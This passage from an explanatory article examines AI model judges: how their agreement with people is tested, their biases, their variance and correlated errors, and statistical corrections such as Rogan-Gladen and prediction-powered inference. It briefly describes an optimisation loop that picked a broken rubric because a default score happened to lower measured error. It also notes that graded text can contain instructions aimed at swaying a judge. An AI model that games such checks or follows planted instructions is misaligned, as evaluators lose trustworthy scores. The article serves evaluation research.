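|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEBaB (restaurant reviews) | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.77 to 0.79 | All 11 |
| Flickr8k-Expert (image captions) | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.64 to 0.85 | None of 10 |
| Loneliness | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.18 to 0.61 | None of 11 |

On CEBaB, every model increased the group's agreement. On Loneliness, the best model reduced the group's agreement from 0.90 to 0.61, and the model's agreement with individual people was even lower. Only two of the three pairs of raters in a group of three include the model, so if the two humans still agree at 0.90, the pairs that include the model must average about 0.47.

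Across all datasets, models passed in 71 of 201 cases when the prompt told them to reason step by step. This rose to 95 when Omar and colleagues counted each model's best result from up to five prompting methods. The higher figure is somewhat optimistic, because a company wouldn't know in advance which method would work best. The dataset usually mattered more than the prompt. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most successful model, failed with every method on 4 of the 20 datasets.

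A judge model that suits one task can fail at another. GPT-5.6 Luna, which Artificial Analysis uses to grade HLE-Diamond and GDP.pdf, reduced agreement on the news summaries in SummEval from 0.60 to 0.52, below the minimum of 0.56. Luna may still be a good judge for HLE-Diamond, because comparing an answer with a reference involves less judgment than rating a summary. Each use therefore needs its own test, for which about 100 items are often enough.

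The images in one dataset, CIFAR-10H, have known correct labels, so Omar and colleagues could check whether the test had made the right decisions. Of the 45 combinations of model and prompt they tried, nine were at least as accurate as the average person. Eight of those nine passed the test, and none of the less accurate ones did. In simulations, the new test also accepted more of the better-than-human models than the original test did, and wrongly accepted worse ones at the same rate.

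### When people disagree for good reasons

Some disagreement between human raters is error. If two people count back 60 days from the end of a contract and get different dates, at least one of them has miscounted. Asking more people or having them discuss the answer usually helps, and a model judge that disagrees with the person who miscounted may be right. Vague instructions also cause avoidable disagreement. In EuroExec, the correlation between two experts' scores was 0.29 on the general rubric but 0.52 on the checklists, which asked about specific points.

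But people can also disagree because they want different things. One manager may want only the date, while another wants an explanation of the renewal clause. A company could use a majority vote to find out which message more managers prefer, but the other managers wouldn't be wrong. A judge trained or chosen to match the majority would apply that preference to everyone.

AltRA-Test checks whether a model preserves what the whole group of raters has in common, so a model can pass while disagreeing with a minority of them. Omar and colleagues found this on DICES-350, a set of chatbot conversations that people from different backgrounds rated for safety. Four models passed when they pooled all the raters. But when they ran the test separately for 13 groups, defined by age, education, gender and race, only Gemma 3 12B passed in every group. The other three failed among Latinx raters.

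Separate tests require at least three ratings per item from each group, which many datasets don't have. Omar and colleagues suggest a stricter alternative for researchers who want to preserve differences of opinion but don't know the raters' backgrounds. Under it, a model also fails if it increases agreement by more than the margin, since the increase may mask real differences between people.

Passing the test also means little when people hardly agree with each other. In the simulations, a model that chose labels at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when agreement is at least 0.2. Human agreement was between 0.01 and 0.12 in their datasets of preferences between generated images, videos or speech clips. On tasks like these, a judge might agree with people as well as they agree with each other and still be a poor predictor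 of what the next person will prefer.

Both tests also cover only the replacement of one person in a group, while a platform that relies on a model judge often replaces the whole group. Suppose three people each make independent mistakes on 10% of yes-or-no questions, and a judge makes mistakes on 8%. The judge is better than any one of them, but their majority vote is wrong on only 2.8%. Replacing one of the three with the judge would slightly lower the group's error rate, but replacing all three would nearly triple it. Neither test can detect mistakes that the judge and the people share, because both tests treat human labels as the standard.

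## What errors do model judges make, and do the remedies work?

Agreement figures show how often a model judge and a person differ, but not why. To find the causes, researchers change something that should not affect the verdict, such as the order of two answers, and check whether the verdict changes.

### Position bias

Position bias is a tendency to prefer an answer because of where it appears. Researchers measure it by having the judge compare the same two answers in both orders. If the judge picks whichever answer comes first both times, its two verdicts contradict each other.

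Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on pairs of answers from MT-Bench. They measured how far the first answer's win rate was from the 50% an unbiased judge would give it. Six of the results were:

| Judge | Distance from 50% |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.4 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.3 points |
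| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.5 points |
| Qwen 3 8B | 19.2 points |

Newer models weren't always better. GPT-4o, from 2024, was only 4.5 points away. But the researchers switched off reasoning in GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and several others, so those models may do better in normal use.

A small average position bias can also hide many contradictory verdicts, because preferences for the first and the second answer cancel out. The flip rate, the share of pairs on which the order changes the verdict, avoids this. Among the 16 judges whose flip rate Norman and colleagues measured, the median was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, a harder set with objectively correct answers. GPT-4o mini's flip rate was 13% on MT-Bench and 38% on JudgeBench.

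A judge's position bias on one task is a poor guide to its bias on another. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed little position bias on MT-Bench, at 4 points from 50%. But in *BayesJudge* (2026), the order affected its verdict in 908 comparisons of news summaries, and in 794 of these it chose whichever summary came second. GPT-4o mini also mostly favoured the second summary in that study, but *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that the same model favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. A service therefore can't correct for position bias by subtracting a fixed amount.

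Flip rates, the share of verdicts that change when the two answers are shown in the opposite order, can be high. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) tested four judges that had to choose between two summaries, with no ties allowed. Their flip rates ranged from 24% for GPT-OSS-120B to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) found an average of 55% among four older open models. A judge that chose at random would flip half the time, so a rate clearly above 50% means that the order is systematically affecting the verdicts.

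The usual remedy for position bias is to grade each pair in both orders and count a contradiction as a tie, which doubles the number of judgments. GDPval-AA randomises the order instead, so that no model benefits on average. Suppose a judge recognises the better answer in 70% of pairs and always picks the first answer in the rest. With random order, the better answer wins 85% of the time. With both orders, it wins 70% and ties 30%, which also gives 85% if a tie counts as half a win. Both remedies make the comparison fair, but neither reliably gives the right verdict in the 30% of pairs where the judge followed the order.

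The order of criteria also affects rubric grading. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) compared rankings made with a fixed order and a balanced one. Even GPT-OSS-120B, the least biased judge in the study, ranked a different answer first in 21% to 38% of cases. Shuffling the order evens out the effect but doesn't necessarily bring the scores closer to human scores.

### Length and style

Model judges often prefer longer answers, but they may be favoring completeness rather than length, since longer answers are often more complete. *Judging the Judges* (2026) separates the two explanations by testing judges on answers padded with filler, where the longer version is no better, and on answers cut short, where the longer version is more complete.

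Three of the five judges tended to prefer the padded answers, while a Claude model leaned slightly against them. These four judges all chose the complete answer over the shortened one at least 88% of the time. The three that preferred padding could therefore recognise missing content, but they also gave credit for words that added nothing.

Norman and colleagues found almost no length bias. The correlation between the difference in answer length and the verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. They warn that they used only one prompt and one way of measuring length. Their measure also uses ordinary answers without separating length from quality, so it could miss a preference for length if the longer answers were slightly worse.

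One remedy is a length-controlled win rate, which *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes. A statistical model estimates how much length contributes to the judge's choices:

log-odds that A beats B = difference in quality + effect of the difference in length

The software then removes the length term and recalculates the win rate. If quality contributes 0.4 and length 0.8, model A wins 77% of the comparisons but has a length-controlled win rate of 60%. The adjustment made scores harder to manipulate and brought them closer to the Chatbot Arena rankings, which suggests that judges gave length more weight than human voters did. But if a model's answers are longer because they contain more useful information, the adjustment can underrate it.

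Style is harder to adjust for because no single number measures it. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes judges that overrated code when it had clear names, a tidy structure and helpful comments, and gave too little weight to defects that appear only when the program runs. Running the code is a more direct remedy than adjusting the score.

### Self-preference

If a judge often prefers its own answers, those answers may simply be better. Researchers can allow for this by comparing how different judges grade the same answer.

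In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models answered medical questions and then ranked all eight answers. All eight ranked their own answers higher than the rest of the panel did, by an average of 1.22 places. This included two Qwen models whose answers ranked last overall. Knowing which model wrote an answer didn't explain the bias, so hiding the names would not remove it.

Awuni and colleagues applied the same idea to model families. Each judge compared answers from smaller or larger relatives of the four judges, but never its own. The table shows each family's share of the points, with a win counting as 1 and a tie as half:

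| Family | From its own judge | From the other three judges | Difference before rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 points |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 points |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 points |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 points |

Comparing each judge's score for its own family with its average score for the others would have been misleading, because the families' answers differed in quality. The Yi judge favored its own family, giving it 49.7% when the other judges gave it only 42.1%. The comparison would have missed this bias, because Yi's answers were the weakest and the Yi judge gave the other families an average of 50.1%. It would also have shown a 16-point bias for the Qwen judge, about half of which came from Qwen's stronger answers.

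The family effect remained when the researchers took human preferences into account. Part of it may come from familiarity, since text from a judge's own family was more predictable to the judge. Adjusting for this reduced the measured effect by 61%, though that doesn't prove that familiarity is a cause.

A judge may also pick its own wrong answer because it can't tell which answer is right. To allow for this, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. On a reading test, Llama 4 Scout chose its own wrong answer over a correct one with an average probability of 35.3%. For other models' wrong answers, the average was 28.8%, so only the 6.5-point difference counts as self-preference.

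Across 37,448 comparisons, only about 10% of the self-preference measured by earlier methods remained after this correction. Most of the judges were older or smaller models, and self-preference was stronger in some of the bigger ones. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, Qwen2.5-72B still had 19 points of excess self-preference.

These findings are compatible with the larger effects in the other two studies. In the earlier contract task, a judge that counts back from 1 January would give 2 November as its own answer and approve the same date from any other model. It would seem to favour itself when compared with more accurate judges. Roytburg and colleagues' test would not show self-preference, because the judge makes the same mistake whoever wrote the answer. Models from the judge's family could still benefit on a leaderboard, because they are more likely to share its mistake.

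#### Balancing the judges

A service can exclude judges from the tested model's family, but different models then face different judges, some stricter than others. A panel of judges from several families uses the same judges for every model. If one judge in three gives its own family an extra 6.7 points, the average in Awuni and colleagues' study, that family's panel score rises by about 2.2 points. A developer with no model on the panel gains nothing, so the panel reduces the bias, but some developers still benefit from it.

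Small advantages can matter when models have close scores. The 6.7-point effect was larger than eight of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0, a chat model leaderboard. Asking judges to reason step by step is not a dependable remedy either. Roytburg and colleagues found that this reduced self-preference in some cases but seemed to increase it in Qwen models.

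Artificial Analysis checked whether the three judges in its legal test, LAB-AA, favoured their own model families. It reports "minimal bias" but gives no figures or method.

If the service compared the judges' verdicts on the same documents, it could tell whether one judge was more generous to its own family than the other two were, but it could not detect a preference that all three share. Epoch AI, for example, found in November 2026 that models preferred their own output to better human work. The result also applies only to pass-or-fail legal criteria. In a test such as GDPval-AA, where judges decide which submission is better overall, they can more easily favour a familiar style. OpenAI's grader for the same tasks was less accurate on work by OpenAI's stronger models.

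### Verdicts that change between runs

A judge can give different verdicts on the same material. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), Qwen 3 gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of MT-Bench items. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, makes verdicts much more consistent. Earlier studies cited by Norman and colleagues found that judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature 0, but as little as 70% at temperature 1.

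A judge's verdicts still vary somewhat when the service fixes the model version. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found a roughly 40-fold difference in stability between judges, and most of the verdicts that changed were on nearly tied pairs. Single verdicts on close pairs are therefore the least dependable.

Random variation in a judge's grades partly cancels out in an average score. For *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, GPT-4o mini graded the same 200 answers per task ten times. The 95% confidence intervals for the average scores were 0.009 to 0.021 wide. This was precise enough to separate strong models from weak ones, but the gaps between models next to each other in the ranking were often about as small as the intervals.

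A service can also grade each answer several times and take the majority verdict. If a judge has an independent 80% chance of being right each time, the majority of three runs will be right about 90% of the time. But *Pinned and Still Unstable* found that uncertainty about the order of neighbouring models came mainly from which prompts the test included. In that case, adding prompts would help more than regrading the same answers.

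Repeating a judgment also doesn't correct an error the judge makes every time. A judge that always chose the first answer, for example, would be perfectly consistent. In Norman and colleagues' study, Qwen 3 8B had the highest self-agreement of any judge, 0.992 out of 1, but also the largest position bias.

Changes to the prompt can also affect a judge's verdicts. RAND's tests, described earlier, showed that a more detailed rubric can greatly increase a judge's errors. Wahi rewrote a judge's rubric over six rounds, but the judge's agreement with the reference scores stopped improving. The only dependable gain came from fixing the order in which the judge produced the parts of its output. A service that changes its prompt therefore needs to test the judge again.

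### Correlated errors

Three judges are most useful when they make different mistakes. Suppose each of three judges is wrong on 200 of 1,000 answers. In one case their errors are independent. In the other, all three are wrong on the same 100 answers, and the rest of their errors are independent:

| | Independent errors | Half of each judge's errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| Majority is wrong | 104 answers | 131 answers |
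| All three are wrong | 8 answers | 101 answers |

The majority vote still helps when the judges share errors, but a unanimous verdict becomes much less reassuring.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent judges a panel is worth. If *k* is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors:

effective number of judges = *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

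The nine judges, from seven model families, read pairs of sentences and decided whether one followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so together they were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. At the same correlation, three judges would be equivalent to 1.7 independent ones, and no number of judges would be equivalent to more than 2.6.

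All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items, but 9.1% of those verdicts were wrong. The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of all items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. However, a service would need some correct answers to know which judge was best.

Many of these items are ambiguous, and Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as correct. Some of the shared "errors" may therefore be reasonable readings. But the panel was still equivalent to only 2.7 judges on items where at least 80% of people agreed, and 2.0 on RewardBench, a test of choosing between two answers.

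A panel can be worthwhile even when its judges make correlated errors. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of models and prompts to check labels for online shopping data. These 21 judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, yet the panel beat every individual judge. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt.

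Models from different developers can still make similar mistakes. In Kohli's study, the most closely correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Models also share mistakes when answering questions. According to Kohli, a 2025 study of more than 350 models by Elliot Kim and colleagues found that on some benchmarks, models agreed on wrong answers 60% of the time. Shared behaviour may also influence judges' preferences. Awuni and colleagues cite 2025 research by Shashwat Goel and others, who found that judges favour models that function similarly to them.

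### Missing information

A model judge can't detect that an answer contradicts a source document if it hasn't received the document. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, describe a system that received three passages and replied that they didn't contain the cost of adding a second floor to a house. A judge that received only this answer found nothing wrong in three runs. When it also received the passages, it pointed out that one gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

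The researchers, who work at the company Hosho, tested three judges with and without such source material. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faulty items a judge flags and the share of correct items it leaves alone. Guessing scores 0.5. On a test of whether text matched its source, the judges scored 0.565 to 0.587 without the source and 0.775 to 0.795 with it. Having the source made more difference on this test than the choice of judge, even though the most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest.

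Supplying the source can be inexpensive because a judge may need only a small part of it. With only the most relevant 11%, a judge found 98% of the errors it found with the full text. But the service has to select the right passages, because a plausible but wrong document raised false alarms from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer.

Giving the judge a reference answer helped on questions with one correct answer, but on news summaries it was no better than giving the judge nothing extra. Adding a reference summary to the article removed 82% of the precision the judge had gained from seeing the article. A good summary can include different facts from the reference, and a judge may mistake those differences for errors.

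A judge that lacks information can do more harm when a system revises its work in response to the judge's feedback. In a test of following instructions, a system initially met 84% of the requirements, but only 70% after feedback from a judge that hadn't seen the task. A judge that saw the user's request but not the detailed requirements lowered the figure nearly as much. Telling the system only to revise its answer raised the initial figure to 87%, and giving it an exact list of the failed requirements raised it to 90%.

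Kumar and colleagues wrote down 83 predictions before their experiments. Of the 81 they tested, only 32 met the standard they had set, though 50 went in the expected direction. Their measurements therefore deserve more weight than the general theory of judging they proposed.

### Fixed checks and judges with tools

Wahi argues that fixed checks should be able to overrule a judge. In one of Wahi's prototypes, software repeatedly rewrote a judge's instructions to bring its scores for code closer to the reference scores. One rewrite replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge stopped giving ratings, so the software recorded a default of 3 out of 5. Because 3 was close to the average reference score, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the software selected the broken instructions as the best.

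A simple rule rejecting any output without ratings would have caught this. In Wahi's current system, a failed mechanical check blocks a change even if the judge approves it. In AA-AnalystAgent, by contrast, the code can only turn a fail into a pass. The better design depends on which mistakes the code can identify with confidence. Matching numbers can prove an answer right, and a missing file or a failed test can prove it wrong.

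Wahi's article describes experience with ten small test suites, not a controlled comparison, so it doesn't show how much such rules improve grading in general. The rules also can't decide whether an argument is convincing or whether a summary leaves out something important. A judge still has to make those judgments, and the text it grades may contain instructions meant to influence its verdict.

Judges with tools can gather some of the missing evidence, for instance by opening the calendar in the contract task, running code or looking up a medicine's current prescribing information. Some follow a fixed list of checks, while others choose each check based on the results of earlier ones.

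Tools do not always improve a judge's verdicts. You et al. compared five tool-using judges on three benchmarks and found uneven gains on tests of which answer people prefer. This makes sense because looking up a fact helps only when the verdict depends on that fact. Tools also add cost and new ways to fail. A search may return an outdated page, and a program may test the wrong thing.

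## Can statistics correct for an imperfect judge?

A judge will still get some verdicts wrong after a service has balanced the order of the answers and supplied the right documents. If people grade a sample of the same outputs, the service can estimate how often the judge errs and how far its errors have moved the overall score, though statistics can't identify which verdicts are wrong.

### How errors move a score

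The calculation needs two error rates. Sensitivity, *q*₁, is the share of correct answers that the judge marks correct. Specificity, *q*₀, is the share of incorrect answers that it marks incorrect. If θ is the tested model's true accuracy, the judge passes a share *q*₁ of the correct answers and, by mistake, a share 1 − *q*₀ of the incorrect ones. The raw score, meaning the share of all answers that the judge passes, is therefore on average:

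expected raw score = *q*₁θ + (1 − *q*₀)(1 − θ) = (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)θ + (1 − *q*₀)

For a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, this comes to 0.6θ + 0.3:

| True accuracy | Expected raw score |
|---|---|
| 0% | 30% |
| 40% | 54% |
| 75% | 75% |
| 90% | 84% |
| 100% | 90% |

This judge's two kinds of error cancel out only when a model's true score is 75%. It scores weaker models too high and stronger ones too low, so a true gap of 10 points between two models appears as 6.

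A published agreement rate is not enough to work out the error. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 66.7%. These three judges all agree with people on 83.3% of its answers:

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Expected raw score |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 100% | 50% |
| 90% | 70% | 70% |
| 100% | 50% | 83.3% |

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that a judge with an agreement rate of *r* can misstate a score by up to 1 − *r* in either direction. At the 85% agreement often quoted from MT-Bench, two models must be more than 30 points apart for the raw scores to be certain to rank them correctly. That is a worst case, but leading models are often only a few points apart.

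### The Rogan-Gladen correction

If the service knows the two error rates, it can run the formula backwards:

corrected score = (raw score + *q*₀ − 1) ÷ (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to model judges. For the judge above, it changes a raw score of 70% to (0.7 + 0.7 − 1) ÷ 0.6, or 66.7%.

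In practice, the service has to estimate the error rates from a calibration set, which is a set of outputs that both people and the judge have graded. The corrected score then has two sources of uncertainty, the test and the calibration set. If *p* is the raw score, *n* the number of test answers, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ the numbers of incorrect and correct answers in the calibration set, then:

variance = [*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − θ)²*q*₀(1 − *q*₀)/*m*₀ + θ²*q*₁(1 − *q*₁)/*m*₁] ÷ (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)²

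The 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 times the square root of this variance on each side of the corrected score. Lee and colleagues also make slight adjustments for small samples. With 100 human-labelled examples of each class and a very large test set, the corrected score is 66.7% ± 8.2 points. With the same labelled examples but only 1,000 test answers, the margin is 9.5 points.

A service that ignored the judge's errors would report 70% ± 2.8 points for those 1,000 answers, and that interval would not contain the true accuracy. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with these error rates 10,000 times at each of 21 levels of accuracy. Intervals around the raw score almost never contained the true accuracy except at a few levels, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

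The variance formula divides by the square of Youden's *J*, a measure of judge quality equal to *q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1. *J* is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. If *J* falls from 0.6 to 0.2, this division alone triples the width of the interval.

The correction also works for grades with more than two levels, but it then needs an error rate for every combination of true grade and judge's grade. Lee and colleagues simulated 1,000 conference papers graded on a six-level scale by a judge biased towards the middle grades. The judge gave 312 papers a "weak accept" when only 250 deserved it, and the correction reduced this to about 265.

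A company may only need to know whether its chatbot's failure rate is acceptable. For this, *Noisy but Valid* (2026) adjusts the pass mark instead of the score. Suppose the company tolerates failures in 10% of answers. The judge in the example catches 70% of failures and wrongly flags 10% of good answers, so it would flag 16% of answers from a chatbot that fails exactly 10% of the time (0.7 × 10% + 0.1 × 90%). The pass mark therefore becomes 16%. A chatbot with 14% of its answers flagged would pass, since its true failure rate is about 6.7%.

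#### When human grades alone are better

The 200 human labels in the example could instead have been used to grade a random sample of the model's test answers. The average of those labels would estimate the model's accuracy to within 6.5 points without a judge, which is better than the corrected judge's 8.2.

Lee and colleagues calculated when their correction beats human grading with the same number of labels, assuming an unlimited test set. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85% for the correction to be better. Even at 90%, it is better only for models whose true accuracy is between 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes was good enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, which they describe as easier, GPT-4.1 mini was good enough.

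The correction could still save a lot of human grading if the labels can be reused. Two hundred human grades of one model's answers measure only that model, but if the judge's error rates are the same for every model, one calibration set is enough for a whole leaderboard. Reuse also makes it easier to collect incorrect answers for calibration, because they can come from a weaker model. If a model is right 95% of the time, people have to grade about 2,000 of its answers to find 100 incorrect ones.

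### Sharing one calibration set across models

Suppose a rival has a raw score of 74%. With the same error rates, its corrected score is 73.3%, so it leads by 6.7 points. But perhaps the rival's wrong answers are more persuasive, and the judge's specificity on them is only 0.55. The corrected score is then (0.74 + 0.55 − 1) ÷ 0.45, or 64.4%, and the rival is behind:

| | Raw score | Corrected with shared error rates | Corrected with the model's own error rates |
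|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 70% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Rival | 74% | 73.3% | 64.4% |

The confidence interval would not reveal the problem. When two models share a calibration set, a mistake in the estimated error rates shifts both scores by nearly the same amount and mostly cancels out of the difference between them. With a very large test set, the service would report that the rival leads by 6.7 ± 1.2 points. If the service instead labelled 200 answers from each model separately, it would find the rival behind by 2.2 ± 14 points and correctly conclude that it can't tell which model is better.

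Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, warned in May against sharing calibration by default. The error it adds to a model's score is:

bias = [θΔ*q*₁ − (1 − θ)Δ*q*₀] ÷ *J*

Here Δ*q*₁ is the judge's sensitivity on the tested model minus its sensitivity on the model that supplied the labels, Δ*q*₀ is the same difference for specificity, and *J* is the judge's quality on the model that supplied the labels. For the rival, the formula gives 0.356 × 0.15 ÷ 0.6, or 8.9 points. The formula magnifies any mismatch in these rates more when the judge is worse.

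Fiedler tested this on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions with known answers. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered the questions. A judge read each model's reasoning without the final answer and decided whether it led to the correct one. In biology, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but the estimates were far off:

| Estimate of Gemma's lead in biology | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
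|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | −12.7 points | −11.5 points |
| Rogan-Gladen, labels from Qwen only | −33.0 points | −21.8 points |
| Rogan-Gladen, labels from each model | −0.2 points | −6.6 points |

The 95% intervals in the first two rows lie entirely below zero, so the shared correction enlarged an error that already looked statistically significant. Separate labels removed the false significance, but the intervals were then around 100 points wide. Most of the mismatch came from sensitivity, as Mistral Large accepted 99% of Qwen's correct reasoning but only 75% of Gemma's.

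Fiedler recommends measuring *J* for each model and checking whether the difference could be zero. This check would have flagged a problem in biology but not in maths, where the difference in *J* was within the margin of error. Yet with Mistral Large as the judge, the shared correction turned a near tie into an 8.9-point deficit for Gemma, with an interval that excluded zero. The check also requires labels for every model, so sharing the correction saves less labelling than intended.

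These judges had a hard task, and their *J* was as low as 0.09. A judge that only compares answers with a reference should do much better. But error rates can differ between models even when the judge treats them alike. Suppose an answer must meet all 13 criteria in a rubric, and the judge overlooks 10% of missed criteria and wrongly fails 1% of those met. An answer that misses one criterion passes about 9% of the time, and one that misses two passes about 1% of the time. If a strong model's failed answers usually miss one criterion and a weaker model's usually miss two, the judge's specificity is about 91% on the strong model and 99% on the weaker one.

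### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference avoids the problem by using labels from the model under test. People grade a random sample of that model's answers, and the judge grades the same sample and a much larger set. The estimate is:

score = judge's average on the large set + average of (human grade − judge's grade) on the sample

Suppose the judge passes 70% of the large set. In a sample of 200, it passes 139 answers and people pass 132. The judge's pass rate on the sample is 3.5 percentage points higher than people's, so subtracting 3.5 points from 70% gives a corrected estimate of 66.5%. The method doesn't require estimating sensitivity and specificity separately, and it works for any numerical score.

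A refined version, PPI++, weights the judge's contribution based on how closely its grades follow the human ones. If the judge is useless, the weight falls towards zero, leaving only the human average. The Rogan-Gladen formula, in contrast, becomes unstable as *J* approaches zero.

With the example judge, 200 labels and a very large test set, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | 95% margin |
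|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen, 100 labels of each class | ±8.2 points |
| Human grades alone | ±6.5 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±5.6 points |
| PPI++ with the best weight | ±5.1 points |

The drawback of prediction-powered inference is that the sample must resemble the test. Suppose a service used the earlier calibration set of 100 correct and 100 incorrect answers. The judge would pass 120 of the 200, overstating the share of correct answers by 10 points, so prediction-powered inference would lower the test score from 70% to 60%. The Rogan-Gladen correction would still give 66.7%, because it requires only that the judge's error rates be the same in both sets, even if the share of correct answers differs. Lee and colleagues prefer it for this reason.

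Fiedler showed that prediction-powered inference needs new labels for each new model. Reusing another model's labels and assuming that the judge's error rates carry over makes the method identical to the Rogan-Gladen formula.

On the biology questions, only PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but it estimated a lead of 13 to 15 points when the true lead was 4.8. Three of its four intervals lay entirely above the true lead. All four runs used the same random split of the questions, so an unlucky split may explain part of the error.

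### Why correction saves little on the newest models

Raw scores can be most misleading when the tested models are better than the judge. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and a service uses its answers as the answer key. Model A gets the same 80 right and 5 more, and model B gets the same 80 right and 15 more. On the 20 questions the judge got wrong, every correct answer counts as a mistake. Model A therefore scores 95% and model B 85%, although their true accuracies are 85% and 95%.

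Real models don't overlap so neatly, but Dorner and colleagues found that the rankings were still distorted. When they used Llama 3 70B's answers to grade the ten best models on MMLU in July 2024, the order changed a lot, even though Llama answered 79% of the questions correctly.

Human labels can repair this, but the judge then saves fewer of them than one might hope. Dorner and colleagues proved that no unbiased correction of this kind can beat PPI++, and that the gain depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's grades and the human ones:

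value of one human label ≤ 1 ÷ (1 − ρ²)

In the running example, ρ² is 0.38. Each label is worth about 1.6 labels used alone, so 200 do the work of about 320.

Their main theorem is that ρ² can't exceed one half, and a label can't be worth more than two, under these assumptions:

- Every grade is pass or fail.
- People label a random sample of the tested model's answers.
- The method is unbiased and works from the grades alone, without modelling which questions are hard.
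- The judge agrees with people on at least half the answers, but no more often than the tested model is right.

The theorem's last assumption means that the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades. Suppose a model answers 950 of 1,000 questions correctly and the judge makes 50 mistakes. At best, the judge flags all 50 wrong answers and also 50 right ones. Half of its flags are then false, and only people can tell which. In this case, each human label combined with the judge's verdicts gives as much precision as 1.9 human labels alone.

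The theorem holds however high the agreement is, because the limit depends on the judge's error rate relative to the model's. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises from two to four. A judge that gives probabilities instead of verdicts does somewhat better, but Dorner and colleagues found the same limit of two for prediction-powered inference under a similar condition.

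In the experiments, the gain was usually below two even when the judge was stronger than the tested model. With pass-or-fail grades, it exceeded two only when the best models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. The models date from 2023 and 2024, but the proof doesn't depend on which models are used.

For the newest models, the limit matters most on tests where the judge has to assess the work itself. Suppose a service needs 200 expert comparisons like those in OpenAI's GDPval study, at over an hour each, to measure a new model precisely enough. A judge that is no better than the model can at best cut that number to 100. This would save over 100 hours of expert time, but the service would still need over 100 hours for each release.

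The limit doesn't apply where grading is much easier than answering, as on HLE-Diamond. If a model's true accuracy is 70% and the judge has a sensitivity and specificity of 99%, each human label used with the judge is worth about 21 human labels used alone. More careful sampling can also help a little. Dorner and colleagues divided the questions into groups and corrected each group separately, but for frontier models the gain over human grading with the same groups was rarely more than twofold.

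### Separating noise from consistent differences

A service may also want to know what kind of error its judge makes. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has a statistical framework for this, which Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, describe. It treats every score as the sum of several influences:

underlying score = overall average + grader + tested model + grader-and-model pairing + question + length of the answer

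Software estimates each influence and its uncertainty from answers that people and model judges have scored. It also estimates cutpoints, which convert the underlying score into grades on a scale such as 1 to 10. Researchers can leave out terms they don't need and compare how well different versions fit the data.

The grader term measures how strict each grader is overall. The pairing term measures whether a grader is more generous to some models than to others, as in self-preference. Only the pairing term can change the ranking. It also makes shared calibration unsafe, because one set of error rates can't describe a grader that treats models differently.

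In one of the paper's examples, human and model graders agreed less often than they would by chance. Dubois and colleagues estimated how much stricter each grader was than the average and removed that difference. Agreement then rose substantially, so most of the disagreement came from a constant difference in strictness rather than inconsistent judgement. An ordinary agreement figure would look the same in either case, but a constant difference is much easier to correct.

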